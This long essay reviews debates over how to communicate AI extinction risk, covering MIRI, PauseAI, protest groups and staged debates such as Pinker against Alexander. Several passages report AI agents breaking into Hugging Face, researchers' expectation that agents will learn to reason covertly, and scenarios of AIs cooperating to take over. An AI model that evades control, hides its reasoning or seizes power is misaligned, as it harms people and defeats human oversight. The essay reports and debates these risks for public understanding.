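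But Wennerberg blames mild language as much as strong language. In Wennerberg's account, Hubinger reported a chance of human extinction in the tone of someone mentioning that many Anthropic employees play *Magic: The Gathering*. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally, but he buried the estimate in paragraphs of dry qualifications. People who hear a terrible forecast delivered calmly may conclude that the speaker does not mean it. Wennerberg gives some credit to the protest group Stop AI, whose posters say that AI will kill us all.

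MIRI's main reply is that candour works better in person than its advisers expect. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares describes a dinner where people "concerned about AI" raised the risk of terrorists using it. An elected official there answered that he had more urgent fears. He worried about AI that would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and he thought someone might build it within three years. Soares has talked to many officials since mid-2023 and found them more open than his allies assumed. These are his own recollections, and officials who found the idea ridiculous had little reason to meet him.

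The researcher Paul Christiano warns bluntly without claiming certainty. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that a swarm of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. This leaves him room to be partly wrong, but MIRI cannot copy it. If its staff think the odds are much worse than even, quoting Christiano's number because it sounds more reasonable would be the kind of calculation they have sworn off. The main question for readers is whether MIRI's confidence is justified, which was also the subject of the sharpest objection under its own post.

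### A theory that predicts only the end

The first commenter under MIRI's 2024 strategy thanked the organisation for its honesty but disagreed with nearly all of the strategy. The commenter put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80 per cent without a global pause. In the commenter's summary, MIRI argues that a single AI will improve itself until it can do almost anything, and will kill everyone because its values will have almost nothing to do with the ones its makers tried to instil. The commenter thought that anyone able to foresee all this with high confidence should also be able to predict something that others could check before the catastrophe, and did not know of one major confirmed prediction from MIRI in 20 years.

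Yudkowsky's standard answer is that an end point can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. A second reader defended this by analogy with climate science, where scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. A third thought the analogy worked against MIRI, because the same scientists also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070, and nobody would trust them if they couldn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can predict where telescopes will see it along the way.

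Someone else offered a better analogy. Leonardo da Vinci inferred from birds that people could fly, centuries before anyone did, though he had the wrong idea of the wings. Similarly, humans show that intelligence is physically possible, so there is no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have more of it. This is a good argument that superintelligence can exist, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would have the wrong goals.

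Another commenter thought the record was worse than empty. Yudkowsky had underrated computing power and bet on a hand-coded AI, as in the debate with Hanson, and had also mocked neural networks. MIRI's old thought experiments, about genies that grant wishes in disastrously literal ways, had not prepared anyone for language models that mostly do what people ask. The reply was that ChatGPT counts against a claim about superintelligence only if superintelligence will resemble ChatGPT. The logic is correct, but an advocate who sets aside the obedience of today's models as irrelevant cannot consistently give much weight to the models that broke into Hugging Face.

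Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, of the company Mechanize, made the objection most fully after the book came out. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, among the main critiques. Critics tell them that Mechanize's work will destroy the world. They wanted to respond but found no standard argument for that claim, according to a copy of the essay posted with a forum user's comments, *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. They chose to address Yudkowsky and Soares's book because it came closest to one. Stating the full claim plainly at least gives opponents something definite to attack.

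The break-ins of 2026 may yet provide the missing test. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, reports that safety researchers mostly see a crisis of alignment. They expect agents to learn to reason covertly, and such incidents to become more common and more damaging as the agents improve. Security professionals mostly see companies that skipped basic precautions. The essay argues that known methods of control would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, and expresses cautious optimism that control can keep up if companies invest in it. If companies tighten their controls and the incidents still get worse, the safety researchers' prediction will have come true. Even then, the book's last step would remain untested. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would, but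 adds that the agents neither saw humans as obstacles nor wanted to take over completely.

### Starting from jobs, children and data centres

The case for warning about nearer harms starts with how audiences react to the thought of extinction. *From catastrophic to concrete*, which the European think tank Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, gives three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to produce lasting action. People avoid thinking about death. They underestimate anything that grows exponentially, as AI's abilities seem to do. They also see nothing in the story about their own lives, whereas nearly everyone has a job or a child, or knows somebody who does.

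The three organisations then tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The organisations also used surveys from five countries to identify two groups that seemed especially likely to act, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians". They expect that people who organise around everyday worries will make AI matter in politics, and that politicians will then face demand for structural measures that also reduce the larger risks. A message test can support the early part of this argument by showing what people respond to, but it cannot show which laws a legislature will pass as a result.

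Alex McCoy, an organiser, argued for the same approach when he led the left wing of Humans First. He told Transformer that talk of extinction among rich technology workers in San Francisco would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He thought people fight hardest over what is happening to them, so he wanted to build around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these symptoms and said the disease was billionaires and executives whom nobody holds to account. In his view, the people who warn of extinction had been describing the same disease from another angle. In March 2026 Stop the AI Race, a protest about the danger of superintelligence, marched on Anthropic's office. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in San Francisco, a city with a long tradition of protest. One sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", which passers-by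 probably found puzzling.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, openly says that extinction is his main concern, but he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to get there. He would talk to an Ohio family whose father is uneasy about the AI policy at work, whose teenager spends hours on ChatGPT and whose eldest wants to leave college for a job in construction, while a company builds a data centre behind the neighbourhood school. He wants ordinary people to carry the message into their own communities, and to make unsafe AI bad for business. Sherman himself came to the issue directly, through Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. Before he read it, he was a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI.

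### Whether the real concern gets lost

Soares thinks this approach is "too clever by half". He considers it dishonest and says people notice. Someone who argues about the water that data centres use, while privately thinking it a minor issue, will tend to argue badly, and listeners will conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something. He also thinks there may not be enough time to lead people step by step from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones, and that the two need different remedies. A law that deals with deepfakes, or even with terrorists who use AI, does not stop a company from building superintelligence. He has watched friends in Washington press the terrorism argument for years, and as far as he can tell they have not won any measure that would prevent that.

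Anton Leicht, who does not want a popular movement at all, reaches a similar conclusion. He expects that a movement which takes on everyone's grievances will drop existential risk first, because the causes that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres or a child safety bill, do not necessarily make good policy. Mowshowitz wrote in the contents list of *AI #156 Part 2*, in February 2026, that people really hate AI, but "mostly for the wrong reasons". One of Transformer's readers warned that a right-wing administration will not act on existential risk if it becomes one item on a list of left-wing causes, and argued that campaigners should make the case to conservatives in terms of conservative priorities.

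McCoy expected Congress to act on AI whether or not the safety movement took part, and to leave out the movement's concerns if it stayed away. Transformer added that extinction may need a coalition to be discussed at all, because it ranks lowest among the public's worries about AI. It also argued that the causes are connected, since a few companies gaining power over everybody's work is an early stage of a loss of human control that ends in extinction.

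The charge of dishonesty fits an adviser who fears extinction and talks only about bioweapons. It doesn't fit Sherman, who is open about his ultimate aim, and still less someone like Amy Kremer, who came to the subject from outside the safety movement. The objection that this approach leads to the wrong laws is harder to answer. Some measures would serve both causes, such as a rule that nobody may release a powerful model before an outsider has tested it, which is close to what Kremer and other Trump allies asked of the president in May. Other measures would not, and voters who organised to keep a data centre out of their town can be satisfied when the company builds it in the next state.

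### PauseAI's rules for its volunteers

PauseAI's style guide, *Communication Strategy*, takes something from both sides. It forbids "tactical self-censorship", and its reason is much the same as MIRI's. Some organisations hide how worried they are to protect their credibility, and if all of them did, nobody would be left to tell the truth. It tells volunteers to show that they are worried and angry, and to use simple language.

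However, the guide differs from MIRI on how much certainty to express. PauseAI wants volunteers to say that there is a significant chance of disaster soon and that this is reason enough to act, not that AI *will* take over or that superintelligence will arrive in a given number of years. It expects people to dismiss such an extreme scenario as crazy talk, and tells volunteers to respond by citing surveys of experts and the warnings of the three most cited AI scientists. MIRI relies far less on experts' authority because it never expected to persuade most of them. PauseAI also tells volunteers to offer hope, because it thinks dread stops people from acting. They can mention that governments have already banned ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding laser weapons.

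The guide uses nearer harms as evidence for the larger claim. Volunteers are advised to acknowledge that AI is already eliminating jobs and spreading misinformation, and then to say that more powerful AI will make these harms worse unless it is paused. This avoids Soares's first complaint, because volunteers don't pretend to care about something else, and they ask for the same remedy whatever the listener's worry. It does less to answer McCoy, because someone who wants help with a lost job gets an argument for an international treaty. PauseAI also refuses to take sides in party politics or hold opinions on anything outside AI, which rules out most of the alliances McCoy had in mind.

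The British branch chose extinction as the message of its London march on 21 November 2026, which it called the "March Against AI Extinction", according to Shapira (2026) in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*.

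## The case for debating critics in person

A book, march or sponsored video presents one side's case, and the other side answers later, elsewhere or never. In an in-person debate, the audience hears the answer within seconds of the claim. Many advocates debate occasionally, when invited, but Liron Shapira publishes about two debates a week on his YouTube show *Doom Debates*, and Conjecture, an AI safety company led by Connor Leahy, has a standing offer to debate in public.

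### What a live opponent adds

People who would never open a long essay on alignment may well watch two people argue about it, and podcasters know this. When Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate in the autumn of 2026, many would-be hosts contacted him with offers before Pinker had replied, according to his *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Guests also bring their own followers. Shapira has debated Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist whose large YouTube audience mostly comes for advice on lifting weights.

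The audience has been modest so far. Yudkowsky's May 2026 debate against an anonymous opponent had 15,000 views on YouTube by the end of the week. That is nearly twice what ControlAI's videos drew in two years, but a tiny fraction of the views for Coxon's resignation post, which was not a debate. The count also doesn't show how many viewers already followed Yudkowsky.

A better argument is that a live speaker has to answer objections, because an audience will notice if he doesn't. Writers can pass over awkward ones, and Alexander complained that most contributors to the 2023 forum debate on a pause had done so. In November 2026 Shapira debated Craig Kaplan, who owns the web address superintelligence.com. Kaplan puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and thinks he can cut it to below 0.01 per cent with networks of AIs that check one another's work faster than people can think. They clashed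 over whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive beside a "Caesar" AI that wanted to conquer the universe. Shapira says in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* that the two reached little consensus, but Kaplan called it one of his best podcast appearances because of the pushback.

Pressure to answer can also lead two people to find exactly where they disagree. The programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky live on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz was glad that they had reached an "empirical point of disagreement" about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets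 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting then earns more points whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

Hotz thinks that superintelligent AIs would be stuck with that result too, and Yudkowsky thinks they would find a way to cooperate. If Hotz is right, rival AIs may keep one another in check. If Yudkowsky is right, many AIs could turn on humanity as easily as one could. This question could be tested only with two superintelligences, but it is much narrower than "will AI kill us?"

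Debates let listeners compare people's views on the same question. Shapira asks his guests for their p(doom). Kaplan's figure is 10 per cent and the economist Noah Smith's is 0.1 per cent, while the researcher Quintin Pope told Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved". In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira discussed how to live well while expecting a 50 per cent chance that civilisation ends by 2040. Someone who listens to several of these episodes learns that informed people's estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, and hears how each person responds to objections.

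Refusing a debate gives the challenger something to use against the person who refuses. Before the May 2026 debate, Yudkowsky's opponent spent weeks posting that Yudkowsky was chicken and would back out. Pinker's refusal got similar treatment in October, when Shapira (2026) devoted a segment of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* to the question "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" This argument is about appearances, and it only works on people who know about the challenge. But an advocate looks odd if they say that humanity may die within a few years and then have no time to defend the claim.

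### Conjecture's offer and Shapira's show

Conjecture has a standing offer to debate because, it argues, public debate tests ideas, filters out weak arguments, and forces people to stay consistent or adjust their beliefs when new evidence arrives. Most of its staff expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, but the offer also covers other questions, such as whether developers should publish powerful models openly and whether a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence is feasible.

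Anyone can apply to Conjecture by email for a debate, proposing topics and a platform. Conjecture prefers a live stream on YouTube or Twitch and gives priority to people with "more reach and/or prominence", though it promises to explain its refusals. Its earlier debates were between people already deeply involved in alignment research, such as Christiano, but it wanted a broader conversation once AI risk became a mainstream subject. As examples, it pointed to Leahy's debate with Joseph Jacks, an open-source software investor, and Hanson's with the donor Jaan Tallinn on whether to pause AI research.

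One reader was "pretty disappointed" by the offer. The reader thought public debates very rarely converge on the truth, because many things that sound good on a stage fail under careful analysis and speakers feel pressure to say whatever looks good to the audience. This is a strong objection to Conjecture's claim that debates spread truth. It is a weaker objection to the claim about consistency, because a false statement on video is still public, and others can take their time showing that it is false. Alexander also thinks in-person debates are bad for truth-seeking, but he challenged Pinker anyway because he wanted Pinker to answer for what he had written.

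The stated mission of Shapira's show, Doom Debates, is to make the public aware of "imminent extinction" from AI and to build "the social infrastructure for high-quality debate". These aims can conflict, since a host who wants to alarm people has a reason to prefer guests who lose, but Shapira's practice is better than that suggests. According to Shapira in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, he debated Hanson for two hours in 2024, starting where Hanson and Yudkowsky had stopped in 2008. In another episode, with a guest who accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, Shapira tried the "ideological Turing test", which means stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent accepts it, and they found some common ground about a quarter of an hour later.

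Money may create the opposite incentive. Donors fund the show through the nonprofit Manifund, and *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026) includes an appeal for more donations to keep it going. Viewers are more likely to give when they are entertained, and a shouting match can be very entertaining.

### Max Tegmark against Dean Ball

On 21 November 2025 Shapira moderated a debate on whether to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for the ban and also wanted strong public support before anyone lifted it. Dean Ball, a former senior policy adviser in the Trump White House who helped write its AI Action Plan, argued against the ban.

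Tegmark's institute had published a statement calling for such a ban, and Dean Ball had already reacted to it on X. The debate let them do more than post. According to the running order of Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), Tegmark's opening statement took less than two minutes and Ball's less than four, and they then talked for more than 80 minutes before the closing statements. They spent about the first 12 minutes on safety standards and an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that keeps a drug off the US market until its maker has shown that it works and is safe. They then moved on to legal liability, biological weapons and step-by-step regulation. Shapira asked for their p(doom) only after more than an hour.

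That order suits a motion about a policy. Two people who disagree widely about the chance of extinction can still usefully debate who should have to prove what before a company releases a product. With a motion such as "AI will kill us all", a critic can do little except deny it. A policy motion also makes it easier to invite critics who think extinction is the wrong question, though they would still have to discuss superintelligence.

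Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo took part in a different experiment, on whether government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. After some ordinary debate, each man had to make the other's case as strongly as he could, attack his own arguments, and then look for a solution that neither had proposed. The organisers called the format the *Anti-Debate* and asked forum readers what they thought of it. Nobody replied, which is weak evidence for the suspicion that people watch debates for the conflict.

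### Ten thousand dollars for an hour with Yudkowsky

Well-known people get more challenges than they can accept, so they have to choose. Conjecture chooses opponents by prominence. In May 2026, Yudkowsky accepted a challenge from a man who put up $10,000. The man described himself as the director of an AI laboratory and posted under a random-looking username, which Shapira shortened to 47F. Shapira (2026) explained in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* that Yudkowsky did not need the money, since some of the people who worry about existential risk are billionaires. Yudkowsky thought challengers should have some way to show that a debate really mattered to them, and that $10,000 was a good threshold. An escrow company held the money and would pay Yudkowsky simply for turning up.

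Yudkowsky and 47F agreed on Shapira as host. Yudkowsky thinks the word "doom" does harm, so Shapira put the debate on his personal channel instead of *Doom Debates*. He recorded it in advance because Yudkowsky is careful about his media appearances and 47F might have shown his face by accident. Before the recording, 47F publicly predicted that Shapira would refuse to release it, but Shapira released it.

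47F opened by announcing that he forfeited and that the debate was over, but then went on for most of an hour. He mainly argued that saying "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" could incite unstable people to harm AI researchers and their families. Yudkowsky condemned such violence and replied that the chance of extinction was too high for him to keep quiet. They also argued about whether anyone understands language models. Yudkowsky said that researchers have not extracted the algorithms that would explain why these models are as intelligent as they are. 47F thought this showed a basic misunderstanding of how text modelling works, but more than once, instead of making the argument himself, he told viewers to ask their own AI system about the subject.

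Shapira conceded that the debate "may not be the highest quality debate I've ever hosted" but hoped it would bring the subject more attention, and it did bring some. On his livestream of 8 May, Shapira (2026) and his producer agreed that the debate had gone viral and read out viewers' comments, including "Five minutes in, already unhinged". Yudkowsky said he was willing to debate somebody else.

One viewer who shares Yudkowsky's fears was appalled. *Please be serious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes 47F interrupting, yelling and swearing, and grants that Yudkowsky may have looked sane by comparison. But the writer agrees with 47F that Yudkowsky should not have accepted the debate. The writer argues that respected people choose carefully whom they appear with, and that they lose some of that respect with each farce. The writer also objected to Yudkowsky's steampunk costume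 and asked him to keep writing but to stop appearing in public. As evidence that many people already dismissed him, the post cites a poll on a forum for listeners of the podcaster Sam Harris, where 300 of 571 people said not to take Yudkowsky seriously. Anyone on the forum could vote, and nobody asked whether they had ever seen him debate, so the poll is weak evidence of how this appearance affected his reputation.

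The money was a poor filter because it showed that 47F was keen and rich, but not that he had an argument. His anonymity did more damage. Speakers in a live debate are more careful when their reputations are at stake, and 47F had none to lose. Yudkowsky had to answer for everything he said under his own name, while 47F could forfeit, swear and log off. Challengers who want to show good faith could give their names before offering money.

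### Shapira against a queue

A month later Shapira faced a series of challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley for the rationalist community. He copied the format of *Surrounded*, a web series in which one person argues with a circle of opponents. He defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first superintelligences, and that the world will end up lethal even if they succeed. Challengers lined up at the stage. Everyone in the audience had a flag, and the producer called the next challenger when half of them had raised theirs.

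The first man, Igor, lasted under three minutes. He said that training better AI takes exponentially more electricity, so a godlike AI might need more power than there is on Earth. He also suggested that intelligence might have a limit, as the smoothness of a polished ball does, and that humans might already be close to it. Shapira answered that the human brain runs on 20 watts, and that engineers can beat nature's efficiency, as solar panels beat leaves. Igor still doubted it would happen before 2032, and Shapira said that 2032 counted as soon. Then the flags went up. Shapira had not answered the point about a limit on intelligence, which was arguably the more interesting of the two.

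The second challenger, Federico, thought that warnings such as Shapira's would push researchers towards safer work and so slow AI down. Shapira replied that this assumed humanity would react sanely, and that he saw no sign of it. The flags ended Federico's turn after about two minutes.

The third challenger asked what "soon" and "godlike" meant. Shapira said "soon" meant within the next ten years, though he would also call 2050 "pretty soon." "Godlike" meant as astonishing as the society of 2046 would be to someone from the year zero. The challenger expected physical bottlenecks to rule that out within ten years but was unsure about twenty, because AI might by then be improving itself. The question showed that the claim was too vague for Shapira to easily lose an argument about "soon," since the word could mean 2050. People who heard only his opening would not have known that.

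Shapira (2026) published the whole session, including the weak moments. The crowd used flags to show when an exchange had become dull, not to judge who was right. This kept the evening lively but favored arguments the crowd had not yet tired of, and most people at a rationalist conference have heard the basic ones many times.

### Yudkowsky and Irving look for the disagreement first

In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference for alignment researchers. Irving is chief scientist at an organisation named Resolution and used to work at several AI laboratories and at Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2018 he, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate before a human judge, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This was an early method of scalable oversight, which means helping people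 supervise AIs whose work is too difficult for them to check unaided.

Yudkowsky suggested that they begin with a survey. They would take turns stating a belief they expected the other to reject, and the listener would hold a hand near the floor to show slight disagreement or high in the air to show strong disagreement. Yudkowsky went first and said that current human institutions, or anything much like them, could not align a superintelligence. Irving raised his hand high. They then discussed how Resolution hoped to make a difference before choosing scalable oversight as the subject to argue in depth.

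This simple method addresses a real fault of stage debates, where speakers contest everything because every concession looks like a loss. Here nobody had a motion to win, so the speakers could agree freely, and a low hand left more time for something else. Hanson and Yudkowsky took weeks of blog posts in 2008 to get near the root of their dispute. Yudkowsky joked that he and Irving would resolve all their disagreements within the hour, but listeners can at least learn from a survey which disagreements are large.

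A spoken record is harder to use than a written one. The transcript came out on 14 November, three months after the event. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, ran the audio through five transcription services, had an AI model merge the results, and then spent about six hours correcting them. The editor also had to add the hand signals, which the audio did not capture. The people best able to check a technical claim often want to read it slowly, but most debates are never transcribed this carefully.

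### Kokotajlo and Erdil find less to argue about

On 27 November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, was one of three people from Mechanize who had called Yudkowsky and Soares's argument unfalsifiable. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that he had expected a debate but heard much more agreement than he had foreseen.

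Patel began by describing Kokotajlo as someone who believes that AI will probably kill everybody within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately said that he did not think that. He thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless somebody slowed the companies down substantially. The difference matters to anyone trying to judge him. Because he was there, he could correct Patel's honest mistake in seconds, whereas in print it might have stood for weeks.

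The remaining disagreement was mostly about the runaway self-improvement that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over. In this version, AIs speed up AI research with a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data, and ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent. Both thought the gap was not huge, because at either probability civilisation needs a plan and does not have one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will one day need China's signature on a treaty.

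They still differed over whether to pause now, which Erdil thinks is too early, and over how much the good behavior of today's AIs tells us about AIs far more numerous and capable than people. They ended with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, but he expects AIs within a year that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Critics of MIRI had asked for years for forecasts like these two, which anyone can check at the end of 2027.

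The relaxed format may not explain all of this, because friendly formats also tend to attract friendly guests. Kokotajlo and Erdil already agreed that AI might transform the world soon, as did Irving and Yudkowsky, while 47F came to accuse Yudkowsky of endangering people. The best test would be to have a hostile critic go through Yudkowsky's survey, or to have two allies debate a motion on stage.

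| Format | Who set the terms | How long | Who judged | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated debate on a motion: Tegmark and Dean Ball | The host | About 100 minutes | Viewers | Comparing two positions on a policy |
| Paid challenge: 47F and Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky and the man who paid | About an hour | Viewers, mostly in comments | Attention, and an answer to taunts |
| One speaker against a queue: Shapira at LessOnline | Shapira, who chose the claims | 15 minutes for each claim | The audience, with flags | Trying one claim against many objections |
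| Survey, then one topic in depth: Yudkowsky and Irving | The two speakers | 90 minutes | Specialists in the room, later readers | Finding the largest disagreement |
| Hosted discussion: Kokotajlo and Erdil | The host | More than 80 minutes | Listeners | Turning a dispute into probabilities and forecasts |

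## The case for declining a stage debate: Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

In September 2026 Steven Pinker refused to debate Scott Alexander on stage. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has doubted the danger of extinction from AI for years. Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had challenged him. The refusal led to a written exchange with far more argument than they could have fit into an evening on stage. Pinker published his reasons, Alexander published an answer, and Pinker then wrote a second reply several times as long as his first.

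### From the challenge to the last letter

Pinker expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and was still doing so on social media in 2026. On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to meet him "anywhere, anytime". An audience would vote, and the two men would bet on the result. Shapira gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000 in his notes to an episode about that week's news, recorded with the author Robert Wright. He doesn't say who would have put up which sum, though a challenger usually offers the longer odds. Whoever risked the $5,000 would have needed a better than five-in-six chance of winning to expect a profit.

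In another post that day, Alexander explained what had angered him. He accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, the claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone else should laugh them out of the room.

Pinker answered six days later in the online magazine *Quillette* with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He treated the challenge as an invitation to a duel and said he would "delope", or fire into the ground so that nobody gets hurt. He apologised for any unintended offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and wrote that they agreed on almost everything. He denied calling Alexander names but stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doomer scenarios, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.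 He thought rationalists should be able to tell an attack on an idea from an attack on a person.

In the same letter, Pinker says he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relayed The Decoder's report. He thinks careful safety engineering would help prevent these dangers if it were backed by independent oversight, legal liability and human control, and that stories about the apocalypse do nothing to prevent them. He also finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release products came from the circles that had warned about the risk.

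Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He took Pinker's four arguments against superintelligence in order and promised to turn to Pinker's honour afterwards. Pinker's second reply came on 23 November. *Quillette* estimates that the first letter takes 8 minutes to read. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) takes 52 and covers consciousness and altruism as well as intelligence.

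### Pinker's objections to the stage

Pinker calls formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". His quarrel with Alexander illustrates most of his objections to them.

A debate needs a motion, which forces a complicated subject into two sides. Alexander's published estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from one in five to one in three. If the motion were "AI will kill us all", he would have to argue for something he thinks will probably not happen, and Pinker would have to sound less worried than he is.

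Debates also favour sharp remarks over accurate ones. Pinker has taken part in only one debate of this kind, when he and the writer Matt Ridley faced Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton on whether humankind's best days lie ahead. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Although Pinker and Ridley won, Pinker reports that observers did not find the evening edifying.

He adds that a contest brings out "the psychology of dominance". Spectators notice who seems to be in charge, and a speaker who admits a mistake does not seem to be. In his letter Pinker admitted two mistakes: he had underestimated how capable language models would become, and he had not expected AI companies to release them so recklessly. He probably would not have volunteered either admission in an opening statement when money depended on the vote.

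The vote also depends on who buys a ticket. Organisers can partly correct for this by measuring the swing between votes taken before and after the debate, but people who arrive with firm opinions hardly move, and a partisan can vote against his own side at the start and then "change his mind". Experiments can test how live audiences behave, but Pinker's point about bets does not depend on the results. Like Alexander, he favours bets, but he thinks people should bet on predictions that can be checked, and a bet on a vote pays the better performer.

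A bet on extinction has a different problem, because the person who predicted extinction could never collect. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that doomers buy put options, which gain value when share prices fall. Shapira responded by valuing company profits as a doomer would, discounting them for the chance of disaster. He got a price of about 20 times expected earnings, roughly what investors were already paying for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If he is right, someone can expect doom and still have no reason to bet against today's share prices. That leaves bets on what AI will be able to do and when.

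Debaters on a stage also have no time to check each other's evidence. In his letter, Alexander cites research on the intelligence of rats, primates and birds, a statistical analysis of AI test scores and an index of AI ability. Had he cited these on stage, Pinker could only have accepted or dismissed them, and few people in the audience could have told whether he was right. Because the exchange was in writing, Pinker had several weeks to look them up.

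### What Alexander wanted from a stage

Alexander conceded the point about truth-seeking. He wrote that he had proposed a debate because California law forbids duels, and he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. He wanted to put Pinker on a stage, read Pinker's own words to him and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

People can debate to find out which of two views is correct, or to make someone answer for what he has said in public. Two people looking for the truth should be able to change their minds easily, but if a famous professor has misled the public, he should not be able to drop the claim without consequences. Much of what Pinker dislikes about debates, such as the pressure and the audience, is a fault when the aim is truth but serves a purpose when the aim is accountability.

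A stage debate is not obviously a good way to hold someone accountable either. Holding someone to his words requires the exact words, but a speaker who reads them out one sentence at a time chooses which sentences the audience hears, and the person being questioned cannot look up the context. Alexander also wrote that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm, but squirming is a poor measure of guilt, because a confident speaker who is wrong may not squirm, while an honest one who has never debated in public, as Alexander says he has not, might squirm a good deal.

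A stage debate has the advantage that nobody can quietly skip a question. Pinker could have ignored Alexander's open letter, but he answered it at great length and titled his opening section "Really? Really?" Alexander's challenge to debate probably helped, because with so many people already offering to host, silence would have looked like an answer. Alexander got much of what a stage debate would have given him by asking for one in public.

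### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker first argues that the doomer scenarios rest on an undeveloped idea of intelligence. He says they treat it as an amount of power, which people extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment, however clever it is.

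Alexander answers that he needs no theory of intelligence. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model in the series will be more intelligent than humans. He grants that AI is "spiky", better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but expects that with enough progress it will surpass people even at the tasks it is worst at.

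He then argues that intelligence does behave like a single quantity, starting from a result that Pinker himself has defended. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test equals *ag* + *e*, where *g* belongs to the person, *a* is how heavily the test depends on *g*, and *e* covers everything else, such as practice or luck. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and across species, so a chimpanzee really is cleverer than a mouse. For AI, Alexander cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in models' benchmark scores. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, the square root of 0.8, between the factor and a typical score.

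This is strong evidence that AI abilities have risen together, but it doesn't show that they come from one faculty. Vocabulary and running speed also rise together in children aged three to fifteen, because both increase with age. Developers have made successive models larger and trained them on more data, which could raise every score even if the skills had little else in common. In an earlier email exchange with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania similarly wondered whether the long fight over *g*, in which critics made ridiculous objections to a sound concept, had led people to believe in a single scale of intelligence that covers all species and machines.

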